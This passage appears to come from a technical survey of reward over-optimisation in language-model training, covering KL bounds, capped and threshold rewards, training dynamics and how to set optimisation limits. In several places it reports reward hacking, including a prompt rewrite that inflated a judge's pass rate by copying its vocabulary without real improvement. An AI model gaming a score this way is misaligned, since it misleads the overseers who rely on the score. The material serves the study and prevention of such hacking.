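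If the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, the proxy reward can grow without limit while the KL divergence from the base model shrinks towards zero. The policy then behaves almost exactly like the base model, so the user gains almost nothing from the training. This can't happen if large errors are exponentially rare. If an answer overrated by x has probability exp(−x) under the base model, raising the average proxy reward by 10 requires a KL divergence of nearly 10 nats, however large x is. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, weakening the KL penalty can raise the true value without limit, provided the true value is also light-tailed and has no upper limit. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that independence probably does not hold in practice.

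Two open reward models showed no clear sign of heavy tails. The rewards that one of them gave to 16,000 ordinary answers roughly followed a bell curve. A search for inputs with unusually high rewards also turned up little, since the best one was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. Other reward models, or rewards from another source, could still have heavy tails.

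### Choosing a bounded reward

Capping the reward removes the heavy tail. If every reward lies between 0 and B, no answer's probability can grow by more than a factor of exp(B/β), and the KL divergence is at most B/β. With B = 3 and β = 1, an answer that starts at 0.1% cannot exceed about 2%. At β = 0.25 the factor is about 160,000, so the cap also needs a reasonably strong KL penalty.

A cap can also stop a proxy from giving a bad answer a higher reward than a good one. With rewards capped at 2 in the example above, the value to the user at β = 1, 0.5 and 0.25 becomes 1.23, 1.44 and 1.84. This works because the cap is no lower than the reward for the neutral answer. A lower cap would give good and mediocre answers the same reward.

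Wang and colleagues ask which bounded reward a designer should choose, treating the designer as the leader in a Stackelberg game and the KL-penalised policy as the follower. The best reward gives the maximum, B, to every answer whose value is above a threshold and 0 to every answer below it. For each prompt, the threshold equals the resulting policy's average value. With only the slanted and neutral answers, β = 1 and B = 3, this reward raises the value to the user from 1.23 to 1.69.

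The theorem assumes that the designer knows the user's values. In practice the designer uses a reward model, and any bad answer the model rates above the threshold also gets B. In the example with the worthless answer, the neutral and worthless answers would both get 3. The user would still receive 1.68, because the worthless answer starts out rare and the proxy's exaggerated rating no longer gives it an advantage. If the base model gave that answer often, the threshold would promote it just as strongly as the neutral one.

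One test of capping used a method in which a reward model helps choose each word as a language model writes. As the weight on the reward increased, the reward model's score rose, but GPT-4 rated the answers at least as good as the base model's less than 40% of the time. Capping the reward at 2 or 5 lowered the score and improved GPT-4's ratings at high weights. A smoothed version of the threshold reward did better than other ways of rescaling the reward, and GPT-4 rated its answers at least as good about two thirds of the time. That figure counts ties as successes, so two equally good methods would each score above 50%.

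### Errors that help and rewards that stall

The closed-form policy describes the end of training, but which errors matter during training also depends on how the policy learns. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) analyse policy-gradient training in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*. Their simplest case has the same update rule as the example of the corner and bin policies. Each answer's parameter changes in proportion to the answer's probability and to how far its reward exceeds the average.

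Suppose the best answer has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre answer has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 20%, and every other answer has a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.62, so the best answer's parameter rises at a rate of 0.016 and the mediocre one's at 0.284. The mediocre answer soon dominates, and progress then almost stops because the best answer is rare and only slightly better than the new average. If the reward function wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1, only the best answer gains. Shang and colleagues prove that this error can shorten training by an arbitrarily large amount if the best answer is rare enough at the start.

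Underrating a bad answer is usually harmless, because training already avoids it. Overrating a very rare answer has little effect for a while, but the guarantee weakens exponentially as training continues. The worthless answer in the KL example could stay rare in a short run and become dominant in a long one. Errors are harmful when they make a bad answer look best, and they can be harmful when they make a common bad answer look mediocre, because training may stall on it. A true reward that has stopped rising therefore does not always mean that the policy has been optimised too hard.

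Qwen3-1.7B was trained to follow two instructions at once. When one instruction was much easier than the other, giving half credit for each could lead the model to learn only the easy one, while rewarding the model only when it followed both could teach it both. In some cases, however, partial credit worked where the all-or-nothing reward failed.

They also trained four language models with 13 reward models each, using another reward model as the true reward. Accuracy on fixed comparisons poorly predicted which reward model would produce the best policy. A measure that ignores errors that are probably harmless usually did better, but its correlation with the gain in true reward stayed below 0.4. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) found that judges that reason before answering were more accurate than judges that answer directly, but produced worse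 policies in seven of eight matched settings. Another model judged those policies, and a smaller follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive.

### Distance gives only an upper limit

A system can also exploit a score without any change to its weights. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares training the weights, selecting among sampled answers, and rewriting a prompt that the system reuses. In one production system it describes, a prompt change raised a judge's pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0% by copying the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system got no better at identifying defects.

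For all three methods, the KL from the base policy limits how much the average overrating can change:

change in overrating ≤ W × √(KL/2),

where W is the difference between the largest and smallest errors in the score. With W = 1, a KL of 0.02 allows a change of up to 0.1. But moving further does not always mean more hacking. Suppose three worthless answers are equally likely and the score gives 1 to the second and 0 to the others. Raising the first answer to 70% and splitting the rest equally has a KL of 0.280 and reduces the overrating from 0.33 to 0.15. Raising the second to 40% can have a KL of only 0.013, but the overrating increases to 0.40.

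Wahi calculates how the three methods behave in a toy world with five possible answers. Two simple formulas stand in for training and prompting. The base policy has a true reward of 0.31, and the table shows the true reward when each method is used at full strength.

| Method | Score overrates rare answers | Score overrates a common answer |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| Selection | 0.10 | 0.00 |
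| Prompts | 0.60 | 0.04 |

The restricted prompt method is safest when the errors are far from the base policy's usual behaviour, but it does not protect against errors close to that behaviour. These results are exact calculations in an invented world, so they show that no method is always safest, but they don't show how often each one fails in real systems.

Designers also need to check whether a reported KL is for the whole answer or an average per token (a word or part of a word). *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a model on legal questions, and its accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% at step 15 to 33% at step 45, with a recorded KL of about 0.007. If that were the KL for whole answers, the inequality would limit the change in accuracy between those steps to about 8 percentage points. Chance could explain part of the fall, but the recorded figure is probably a per-token average,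 which adds up to a much larger KL over a long answer.

### Setting the limit in practice

To set a limit, a designer has to measure the true reward at several levels of optimisation. The designer can save the policy at increasing KL values and ask people who played no part in training to compare each version with the one before. Reliably detecting a 55% preference for one version takes about 800 comparisons. The designer would then keep the last version that people clearly preferred to its predecessor.

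The designer can make a first estimate without any training. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows how to predict the reward at each KL from the base model's answers alone. If people rate those answers, the designer can reweight their ratings to estimate the true reward as well. The number of answers needed grows roughly as exp(KL), so about 400 might be enough at 6 nats, but 10 nats would take about 22,000. The method cannot account for harmful answers that never appear in the sample.

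Human review is most useful for the answers with the highest proxy scores. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that a proxy's accuracy among the best answers matters more than its average accuracy, because training concentrates on them. For rare but severe harms, the designer also needs to count harmful answers directly. Finding none in 3,000 answers gives 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000.

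The limit for one model may not hold for another. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) replaced the KL penalty with a bonus for varied answers. Models with 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters did not immediately collapse at KL values where a 2.8-billion-parameter model was severely over-optimised.

Reward hacking also depends on how the policy is trained. In *SimHack* (2026), hacking began sooner when the model generated more answers per prompt, and ordering prompts from easy to hard made hacking worse. The paper's method predicts when hacking will begin without running the planned training, with a median error of 11.3%. A designer could use such forecasts to decide when to start checking more often, but they cover only hacking that someone already knows how to detect.
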